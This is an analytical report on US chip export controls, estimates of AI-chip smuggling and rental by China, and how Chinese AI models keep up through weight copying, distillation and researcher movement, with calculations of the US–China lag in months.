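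The United States could extend the 150-day deadline for allied governments once, by up to 90 days. If they still refused to adopt matching rules, it would apply its own rules to their companies' exports. The delay gives Chinese fabs time to stock up. If China kept buying a fifth of the roughly 130 immersion machines that ASML ships each year, it would receive about 11 more in 150 days, or 17 in 240, though it would presumably try to buy more.

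By 9 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the bill but had not yet done so. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported Senator Ruben Gallego's view that the MATCH Act was too broad and might have to wait until the next year. Later that day, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill. The text includes the MATCH Act, possibly with changes from the April version, according to AIAIAI.FYI's summary of a Bloomberg report, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*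 (2026) said the House might vote that week.

The Dutch government opposes the bill and sent its trade minister to Washington on 9 December to argue against it. ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment research firm Morningstar that ASML could lose €5–7 billion in Chinese sales. Morningstar added that ASML could sell most of those machines to other customers, which would reduce the loss. The Dutch objection is also about who decides on Dutch exports, and sales to other customers would not resolve that.

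A law such as the MATCH Act would be harder to bargain away than the present rules because, as ChinaTalk notes, no future president could undo its controls alone. In 2025 the US government restricted sales of chip-design software to China, then lifted the restrictions within two months as part of a deal on rare earths, much as it did with the C919's engines.

If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the allied deadline would fall between late May and late August 2027. UBS expects China to produce immersion machines in volume between 2028 and 2031. Until then, Chinese fabs would have to keep their ASML machines running without ASML, for between a few months and four years, or longer if the ban on parts delayed the Chinese replacements.

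## AI chips that are smuggled, rented, licensed and made at home

The AI chips that the United States tries to keep from China are far easier to obtain than the machines used to make them, because a chip needs little more than electricity and cooling, while an ASML machine in a Chinese fab needs foreign parts and trained engineers for as long as it runs. Most of these chips are designed by the American company Nvidia and made by TSMC in Taiwan.

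AI chips are also small and numerous. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the AI industry, expects Nvidia to sell 5.9 million of them in 2026, at roughly $40,000 for a current model such as the B300. Server makers and resellers then sell them worldwide. Smugglers can move chips in small lots because even part of a shipment provides a proportional share of its computing power, whereas an EUV machine is useless unless it is complete. A company in Beijing can also rent chips in Malaysia and use them over the internet without ever possessing them.

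A follower can't use the chips it acquires to make more chips, so a smuggler has to come back for each new generation, as Soviet buyers of chipmaking equipment did.

### Performance limits from 2022 to 2026

BIS rates AI chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The B300 does 13,500 trillion on 4-bit numbers, so its TPP is 54,000.

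The October 2022 rule covered only chips that had a TPP of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which had the same TPP as the H100 but slower connections to other chips. A year later BIS dropped the connection test and set limits below 4,800 for chips with high performance for their area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which is weak at arithmetic but has fast memory. In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence for the H20 too, and that summer it agreed to grant some. It has approved only limited quantities, according to IFP, a Washington think tank.

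In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. BIS wrote the decision into its rules on 13 January 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for chips of this class, but now judges each application on its merits. IFP rates the H200 as almost six times as powerful as the H20.

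| Rule | Best Nvidia chip China could legally buy | TPP | Compared with Nvidia's best at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | H800 | about 16,000 | equal |
| October 2023 | H20 | under 3,000 | about a sixth |
| January 2026 | H200, with a licence | about 16,000 | about 30 percent |

The limit has returned to its original level, but Nvidia's best chips have more than tripled in performance since it was first set. A fixed limit becomes stricter as the leader's products improve.

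### Smuggling estimates from court cases and customs data

Nobody can count smuggled chips directly. Researchers work either from the cases that have come to light or from gaps in trade statistics.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) starts from indictments and press investigations, which point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents diverted or missing by the end of 2025. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a B300 counts as more than three. Because much smuggling goes undetected, Epoch estimates with 90 percent confidence that the true total is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Its median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

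The 660,000 H100-equivalents that make up that third are about 3 percent of the roughly 20 million that chip companies sold worldwide from 2022 to 2025. For most goods, a control that kept 97 percent of the supply from being diverted would be a success. Here the other 3 percent makes a large difference because the rival's legal supply is so small.

Trade statistics give a second estimate. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, since smugglers have much more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian customs than from Chinese customs.

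The chip research firm SemiAnalysis finds at least about $11 billion of AI chip smuggling into China for 2026. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) starts from a gap in trade figures: China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. This gap alone proves little, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it shipped the server first. A Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence, because servers arriving from Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, and only machines full of AI chips cost that much.

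The dollar figure gives only a rough estimate of computing power. At $400,000 a server, $11 billion buys 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips if each server holds the usual eight. That is 220,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are H200s and about 740,000 if they are B300s. The higher figure would exceed Epoch's median estimate for all earlier years combined, though some of the servers may contain H200s that Nvidia sold under licence.

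SemiAnalysis also believes that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. An H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so that much power would run about 1.1 million of them. This is above Epoch's median estimate but within its range, and it covers a period longer than Epoch's by most of a year. SemiAnalysis sells its detailed data to subscribers, so outsiders can't check how it arrived at the figure.

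Prosecutors have brought cases against some of the larger smuggling networks. One case, linked to the American server maker Super Micro, involves $2.5 billion, according to Fortune. At the same price per server, that would be about 6,000 servers. The defence bill that contains the MATCH Act also includes a Chip Security Act, which in its original form would require exported chips to be able to confirm their location. Officials could then detect a diversion within days instead of reconstructing it from invoices years later.

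### Megaspeed

Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out computing power for training AI models and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. In 2024, US officials began investigating whether it was helping Chinese customers obtain restricted chips (Faisal, 2026, *US Adds Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist in Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*). According to press reports summarised in *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The department then left a proposal to put Megaspeed on the Entity List undecided for months.

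*The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) imagines the matter becoming a public scandal in November 2026. In this fictional scenario, leaks reveal that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with a Megaspeed executive, a suspected Chinese intelligence asset. He resigns, and Nvidia's board reinstates him eleven days later. He tells Congress that he had not believed she was a spy and did not think he had given her confidential information. He also maintains that Nvidia broke no trade laws.

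Hours after his return on 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). BIS will review all their licence applications under a presumption of denial. It cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips, but Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that the rule does not say any diversion occurred. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation.

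Whatever the investigators find, the listing came about two years after they began. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so it grew about sixfold over those two years. An Entity List entry blocks new purchases but doesn't affect chips the company already has. Megaspeed's business was also hard to classify. Most people in the industry considered it legal to rent chips located outside China to a Chinese company, so officials had to find out where the chips were and who was using them.

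### Renting and the rule of November 2026

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million H100-equivalents of computing power are available to rent. It starts from the 20 million sold through 2025 and subtracts those that went to China, those that went to companies without a cloud business, and those set aside for the leading American AI labs. Chinese companies rent only part of this pool, but it is several times the size of all the computing power they own.

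In August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) links the review to Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model that drew attention to the practice. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) announced new restrictions on 15 November, which took effect four days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule that BIS issued.

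According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. That limit equals about 750 H100s or 220 B300s. The rule classifies companies by where their parent company is based, so a Chinese firm's Singapore subsidiary counts as Chinese. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

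The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the final user is headquartered in the United States. It repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had never enforced. The law firm considers the rule's positions on whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies were legal open to challenge.

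Training a leading model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly, so a few hundred are far too few. A Chinese company could rent just under the limit in each of many unconnected data centres, but that would be enough only for running a finished model or for small experiments. The rule should therefore hinder training much more than everyday use.

The first effects of the new licence requirement came quickly. According to Nanos and colleagues, Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and banks had put loans for related projects on hold. But a Chinese company may still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because the requirement applies only to exports and to transfers in foreign countries.

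Unlike a smuggled chip, a rented chip has an owner who can end the customer's access. Some opponents of tighter controls would therefore rather have Chinese companies rent American chips than make their own.

### Licensed H20s and H200s

A government can open or close licensed sales more quickly than any other channel, and these sales can outweigh the other channels. One million H200s would give China more computing power than all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026. Huawei does not plan to have a chip equal to the H200 before the last quarter of 2027, according to IFP.

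The effect depends heavily on which chip the government licenses. Nvidia has proposed a stronger chip for China, the B30A, which MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) lists as not approved by Washington at the time. IFP estimated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new AI computing power as China in 2026 with no exports or smuggling, but less than four times as much with B30A exports. If every American chip company sold China comparable products as fast as it could, IFP estimated that China would obtain slightly more than the United States. IFP opposes such sales, and the last case assumes far larger exports than any government has proposed.

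Manufacturers can't make as many chips as customers want, so each H200 sold to China uses wafers, memory and packaging capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American customer. IFP explains that officials must assess this for each application and refuse the licence if Chinese orders would displace American ones. Applying that test strictly could keep sales small even though the policy permits them. Beijing has also been limiting these sales, because it wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

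### Huawei's Ascend chips and the shortage of fast memory

China's main domestic AI chip is Huawei's Ascend. Its makers need processors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), both of which are scarce. HBM is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor and connected to it by thousands of very short wires. Without these wires, a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

SMIC can probably make enough processors. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that making millions of Ascend processor dies a month would take at most 20,000 wafers. It conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and finer chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. SMIC also has to use that capacity to make phone chips and to supply more than a dozen rival AI chip designers, which explains why those designers complain of a shortage.

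Memory is scarcer. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the United States restricted it in December 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with memory from four sources:

| Ascend model | Chips in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower and cheaper memory, probably Chinese |
| 910C | 430,000 | foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 |
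| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

A third of these chips depend on foreign memory, and only one in six has Chinese HBM. TSMC also reportedly made many of the 910C's processors, so diversion has supplied parts for "domestic" chips as well as whole Nvidia servers.

The 1.5 million chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch expects from Nvidia. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, had earlier estimated the same share. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 chips in 2025, which it called very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. Sceptics had underestimated Huawei's production, but Nvidia's output grew so fast that Huawei's remained a tiny fraction of it.

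The stockpile should run out in 2026. If Huawei then had only Chinese-made HBM, it would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's output. This estimate is deliberately low because it leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, its output in 2028 would be only 11 percent of Nvidia's.

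The reason for the gap will change in the meantime. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers, and it pairs each gigabyte with 2.7 times as much computing power:

73 × 2.7 ≈ 200

By 2028 CXMT, the main Chinese supplier, should have increased the wafers it uses for HBM from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 a month. The gap in memory then shrinks to a factor of 11, but the second factor rises to 9 because Nvidia's processors will have pulled further ahead, so their product is still about 100. Controls on memory account for most of the gap at first, and later the lack of EUV machines becomes the more important limit.

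Huawei's processors lag Nvidia's by about four years. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100 from 2022, and the first Ascend chip that should come close to Nvidia's B200 from late 2024 is due in late 2028. Epoch expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is less than a fifth of what Nvidia will probably make in 2028.

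### Rhodium's scenarios in years

Rhodium Group combined all four channels. It measures the gap by dividing the computing power installed in the United States by all the computing power available to Chinese firms, whether owned, rented or obtained illegally. Its ratios are much lower than IFP's 31 because IFP's figure covers only one year's new chips and assumes no exports or smuggling.

A rough check supports the starting level. The newsletter ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of China's computing power. One writer added up shipments, smuggling, domestic production and cloud access and got 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another, who had not seen that figure, estimated how much computing China's AI companies need and got 2.8 million. In May 2025 the United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, according to the Carnegie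 Endowment (2026). Three-quarters of a world total of 20 million H100-equivalents is 15 million, or between five and six times China's total.

In Rhodium's permissive scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud providers. The ratio peaks at 7 in 2027 and falls to 5 by 2030, or to 3 if China also expands its own chip production. In the strict scenario, the government enforces the rules on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences. The ratio in 2027 then doubles from 6 to 12. By 2030 it reaches 17 if Chinese production grows slowly, but falls to 5 if production grows fast.

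The lag formula turns these ratios into time. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, so *g* is 2.5. That figure covers new chips worldwide, but after a few years of steady sales growth, the total stock of chips grows at the same rate as sales. It is therefore a reasonable guide to the growth of the American stock for now. It may be too high for 2030, so the last column shows the result if growth slows to 50 percent a year.

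| Scenario | Ratio | Lag if the US stock grows 2.5 times a year | Lag if it grows by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, permissive | 7 | 2.1 years | 4.8 years |
| 2027, strict | 12 | 2.7 years | 6.1 years |
| 2030, permissive, slow Chinese production | 5 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |
| 2030, permissive, fast Chinese production | 3 | 1.2 years | 2.7 years |
| 2030, strict, slow Chinese production | 17 | 3.1 years | 7.0 years |
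| 2030, strict, fast Chinese production | 5 | 1.8 years | 4.0 years |

Doubling the ratio from 6 to 12 sounds dramatic, but it adds only one doubling time:

ln(12) / ln(2.5) − ln(6) / ln(2.5) = ln(2) / ln(2.5) ≈ 0.76 years

That is nine months. Raising the ratio from 3 to 6 or from 50 to 100 would add the same nine months, because the starting value cancels out.

By 2030, strict enforcement adds sixteen months to the lead compared with the permissive course if Chinese production grows slowly, and seven months if it grows fast. Under strict enforcement, fast production shortens the lead by sixteen months compared with slow production, as much as enforcement adds when production grows slowly. Officials can influence Chinese production through the controls on lithography machines and HBM, so the controls on tools and on chips partly depend on each other.

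With strict enforcement and fast Chinese production, the ratio of American to Chinese stock falls from 12 to 5 in three years, so China's stock grows about a third faster each year than the American one. Rhodium's projections stop at 2030, but if that trend continued, the two stocks would be equal in about 2035. On the permissive course, they would be equal in about 2034. With strict enforcement and slow Chinese production, the ratio keeps rising and China does not catch up.

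Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of the two courses is most likely, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and Trump's advisers disagree about the controls.

### What the ratio leaves out

H100-equivalents compare chips by peak arithmetic speed, which ChinaTalk cautions is only part of what a chip can do. When a model answers users, the chip often has to wait for data from memory, so memory bandwidth matters more than arithmetic speed. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2028 output at 3.2 percent of Nvidia's by bandwidth, three times its share by arithmetic speed. Comparisons in H100-equivalents therefore understate China's relative capacity to run models.

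For training, it probably makes China look better off than it is. The programming software for Ascend chips is years behind Nvidia's, and more of the chips' computing power is wasted. Even with help from Huawei engineers, the Chinese company DeepSeek could not complete a training run on them and went back to Nvidia chips. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, up to 8,192 in its newest system, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Every chip in Nvidia's rack can reach every other at full speed, which Huawei can't manage across thousands, so the advantage of its larger system depends on how well programmers keep related work on nearby chips.

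*Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China ahead in energy and the United States and its allies dominant in chips and cloud services. American companies have the chips but face limited grid capacity, slow permits and local opposition to data centres, which may slow the growth of the American stock of chips. Slower growth would lengthen the lag for any given ratio, as the table shows, but it would also make it easier for China to reduce the ratio. Cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips, although China has too few chips for power to be its main problem.

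How each country divides its computing power can matter more than the total. American chips also serve advertising, office software and foreign customers, and several AI companies compete for the rest. Suppose the leading American lab uses a fifth of 15 million H100-equivalents and the leading Chinese lab uses a third of 2.7 million. The national ratio is 5.6, but the ratio between the labs is 3.3, which shortens the lag from 1.9 years to 1.3. The shares are invented, and if China's computing power were more dispersed than America's, the ratio between the labs would exceed the national ratio and the lag would lengthen.

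Some chips are also counted toward the wrong country. A chip that a Chinese company rents in Virginia is part of the American total, but it also adds to the computing power available to China. Bresnick (2026) observes in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American cloud infrastructure helps Chinese models spread. When a company in Brazil runs a Chinese model on an American cloud, it helps the Chinese developer win users, but the chips it uses don't count as Chinese computing power.

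### About a year so far

The time the chip controls have added depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that China and a few other restricted destinations had regularly accounted for 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If China had kept buying that share of the world's AI chips, it would have owned 4 to 5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts the actual share at just over 5 percent, or about a million H100-equivalents. Smuggling adds 660,000 by Epoch's median estimate, bringing the total to about 1.7 million.

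The controls thus reduced China's stock by a factor of 2.4 to 2.9, which equals eleven to fourteen months of growth at the current rate. The figure would be a few months higher if the chips that China did not get went to American buyers, as many probably did, and lower if China made up part of the shortfall by renting. The estimate also assumes that Chinese companies would have kept pace with an American investment boom that began after the controls did. If they would have invested more cautiously, the controls explain less of the gap.

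## AI models that can be published, stolen or imitated

China's shortage of AI chips puts it nearly two years behind the United States in computing power, but its best AI models trail American ones by only about half a year. One reason is that a model can cross a border in ways a chip can't. Anyone who obtains its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can copy them. Competitors can also read how its developers trained it, hire those developers, or train their own models on its answers.

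### What has to cross the border

| What crosses | How fast | What the recipient still needs |
|---|---|---|
| File of weights | hours | chips to run it |
| Published method | days to read, months to reproduce | chips, data, engineers |
| Researcher | weeks to months | chips, data, colleagues |
| The model's outputs | days to weeks to collect | a capable model to train, chips, engineers |

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, consists of 2.8 trillion numbers. At one byte each, they fill 2.8 terabytes, which a connection of one gigabit per second can transfer in

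2.8 × 10¹² × 8 / 10⁹ = 22,400 seconds

or about six hours. A laboratory can slow a thief by capping the rate at which data leaves its servers. At one megabit per second, the same file would take about 260 days.

Holding a model of that size in memory takes about twenty H200 chips, and serving millions of users takes far more. The weights don't reveal the training data or methods, so a thief who can't train models has to steal the next generation too. Once weights have been copied, nobody can recall them, as with encryption software. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week someone had posted them online.

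Competitors can copy a method once a paper describes it, and sometimes knowing that it works is enough for them to reproduce it. In September 2024 OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, without publishing how it had trained them. The Chinese company DeepSeek already had the chips and engineers to work out most of the method for itself, and it released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. On Epoch AI's scale for comparing models, R1 scored 139, between OpenAI's o1-mini of September (137) and its full o1 of December (143).

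Researchers who change employers take tacit knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. Wu Yonghui, for example, left a senior post at Google DeepMind in 2025 to lead AI research at ByteDance. One researcher can save a new employer months of failed experiments, but still needs thousands of chips to apply that knowledge.

### Distillation

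Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then picking one. In the original form of distillation, engineers who control both models train the student to match those probabilities. A company that only rents access to a competitor's model usually sees just the finished text, so it sends the teacher many questions, throws out the bad answers and trains the student on the rest. It can also have the teacher grade the student's own answers.

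In distillation, the student model learns how the teacher model handles the kinds of task in the questions, such as fixing a program or using a search tool. It learns little about other tasks, and the teacher's answers don't show how to train a better teacher. Distillation also requires a good deal of absorptive capacity, because the student must already be quite capable to learn long chains of reasoning from examples.

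American companies ban most Chinese customers, so the imitators use intermediaries. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by a Washington think tank, describes "transfer stations" that pass questions to an American model and hide who sent them. It relies largely on figures from Anthropic, which has attributed at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies. Operators linked to Alibaba accounted for 28.8 million of these between 22 April and 5 June 2026, using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages 640,000 exchanges a day but only about 26 per account, no more than an ordinary user might send, which helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect.

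Nobody outside Anthropic has checked the counts, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But independent evidence suggests the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated methods of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

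How much distillation helps is harder to establish. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. SCSP is more careful, noting that test scores can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese engineers' own work. Counts of exchanges don't show how much distillation helped either. Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, the fewest of the four, but DeepSeek's V4 was the most capable Chinese model when it came out. DeepSeek may have used other companies' models, escaped detection, or depended less on distillation.

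### Why an imitator has to wait for the next release

An imitator can't question a model until it has access to the model. A copier's lag is *a* + *r*, where *a* is the time the leader keeps a finished model to itself and *r* is the time the imitator needs to collect answers and train on them. Collection can start almost immediately after release. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, the Chinese company MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new version within a day.

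Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model at the time, from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April, and in June it released Fable 5, which has nearly the same ability, to the public. For anyone who relied on public access, the delay *a* was therefore about three and a half months. An imitator that needed another four months would be four months behind the model Anthropic sold and seven and a half months behind the one it had internally.

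A model trained only by distillation rarely outperforms the model it imitates, but Chinese companies also use other training methods. For instance, they train models on tasks that a computer can grade, such as writing a program, which either runs or fails. Kimi K3 beat every American model in a test of web-page design.

How much Chinese models depend on American ones matters most if the leader slows down. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates home-grown capabilities, which come from Chinese chips, talent and data, from US-derived ones, which come from distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and returning researchers. If American companies paused for six months, a rival with only home-grown capabilities would keep its pace and gain six months on them, while a rival that relied on American outputs would soon run out of new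 ones to learn from.

### How a gap in months is computed

Models take different tests at different times, so analysts first put them on one scale. They use item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, from all the available results. In the version used by CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a model's odds of solving a task are

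odds = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

A model has a 50 percent chance of succeeding at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 91 percent chance if its ability is 400 points higher than the difficulty. A good result on a hard test therefore raises the estimate of a model's ability more than the same result on an easy one, and the estimate doesn't require the model to have taken every test.

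A lead in points can be converted into a backward-looking gap, which is the time since the leader first reached the follower's present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a blog post by scaling01 (2026), calculates this gap for Kimi K3, which scored about 155.5 on Epoch AI's index. That score lies between those of two American models, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out 5.3 and 4.4 months before Kimi K3. Fitting trend lines to all of each country's leading models, instead of using the two nearest models, gives a gap of 6.1 months.

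The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. It is the more useful gap for policy, but it has to be forecast. scaling01 projects that Chinese models will match Mythos Preview in March 2027, eleven months after its announcement, or in December 2026 if Moonshot stays on its own steeper trend.

The choice of tests affects the estimate as much as the method does. Kimi K3 was only about a month and a half behind on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, which gives most of its weight to short programming and office tasks. Chinese developers have concentrated on such tasks. Random error is also large. The 90 percent range for Kimi K3's score is 4.3 points wide, and the best models improve by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI, so the error in the score alone equals almost four months of progress.

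### Four to eight months in 2026

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had vaulted into the top tier within a day of its release. Broader measurements agree that a gap remains:

| Measured by | Chinese model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, overall | average of the best models, 2023 to 2025 | 7 |
| Epoch AI, overall | average of the best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
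| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI, overall | Z.AI's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 |
| UK AISI, cyber tasks only | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 |
| scaling01, with Epoch's index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4–5.3 |

Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the weights. By 2026 the best of these models were Chinese, so Epoch's figure for the open-weight lag is a reasonable guide to the Chinese lag.

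CAISI probably finds longer gaps than Epoch because it keeps some of its tests secret. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident. In CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the Chinese model scored 75 percent on a well-known public programming test, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and never published, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. The two tests measure different skills, so training on public questions may not fully explain why the gap is wider on PortBench, but the PortBench result is safer to rely on. CAISI and Epoch also use some of the same public tests and similar methods, so their results are only partly independent.

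A small gap in scores can also hide a large gap in ability. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 percent in October, the lowest on record. But every model scored above 94 percent on CAISI's school mathematics tests, so even a large difference in ability would show up as only a few points.

On cyber tasks, Kimi K3 scores far below the best American models but seems to be only a few months behind them. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weakness. This could be because American models refuse many hacking requests, which leaves an imitator with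 fewer examples. But UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 matched the best American cyber models of four months earlier, and Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2. The wide gap in scores therefore seems to come mainly from a jump in American models' performance during the spring of 2026.

Epoch's figures fit this. Its four-month lag for open-weight models corresponds to eight points. At the usual 14 points a year, a gain of eight points would take seven months, so American models must have been improving faster than usual.

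In the newest comparison on Epoch's index, which SCSP reported in October, Fable 5 scored 163 and Kimi K3 scored 158. At the usual pace of progress, five points equal about four months. But those models came out in June and July, and the gap grows after a follower releases a model until it releases a better one. American companies first reached Kimi K3's level in about February 2026, so the gap would have been ten months by early December if no Chinese model had passed Kimi K3 by then. Z.AI's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, may have done so.

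### Models that nobody outside can test

Public tests cover only the models that companies let others use. Tang Jie, Z.AI's chief scientist, warned that the gap with the US "may in fact be widening" because American companies have many unreleased models, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

A secret American model much stronger than Kimi K3 lengthens the forward-looking gap, because the follower has further to go. It doesn't change the backward-looking gap, which depends on when American models reached Kimi K3's level. Release dates understate the backward-looking gap only if American companies wait longer than Chinese ones between finishing a model and releasing it. If the American company waits three months and the Chinese one waits one, the models were finished two months further apart than they were released.

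scaling01 thinks that more thorough safety testing in American companies could account for about one such month. Legal uncertainty may also have held back American releases in the summer of 2026, which would have made Kimi K3 look closer to the frontier than it was.

### The limits of November 2026

Within a few weeks in November 2026, the US government restricted Chinese developers' use of rented chips abroad, and OpenAI and Anthropic got better at blocking distillation. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes both as attacks on methods that the Chinese developers had long relied on.

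The best evidence of the effect comes from people who spoke to Reuters about two companies. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model about as large as Kimi K3, in November. One source said defences against distillation had contributed to a delay, and the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

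Less frequent releases lengthen the average gap even if each new model comes as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose a company is five months behind on the day it releases a model. If it releases one every six months, the gap grows to eleven months before the next release and averages eight. If it releases one a year, the gap grows to seventeen months and averages eleven. China's national gap would grow by less, because other Chinese companies release models in the meantime.

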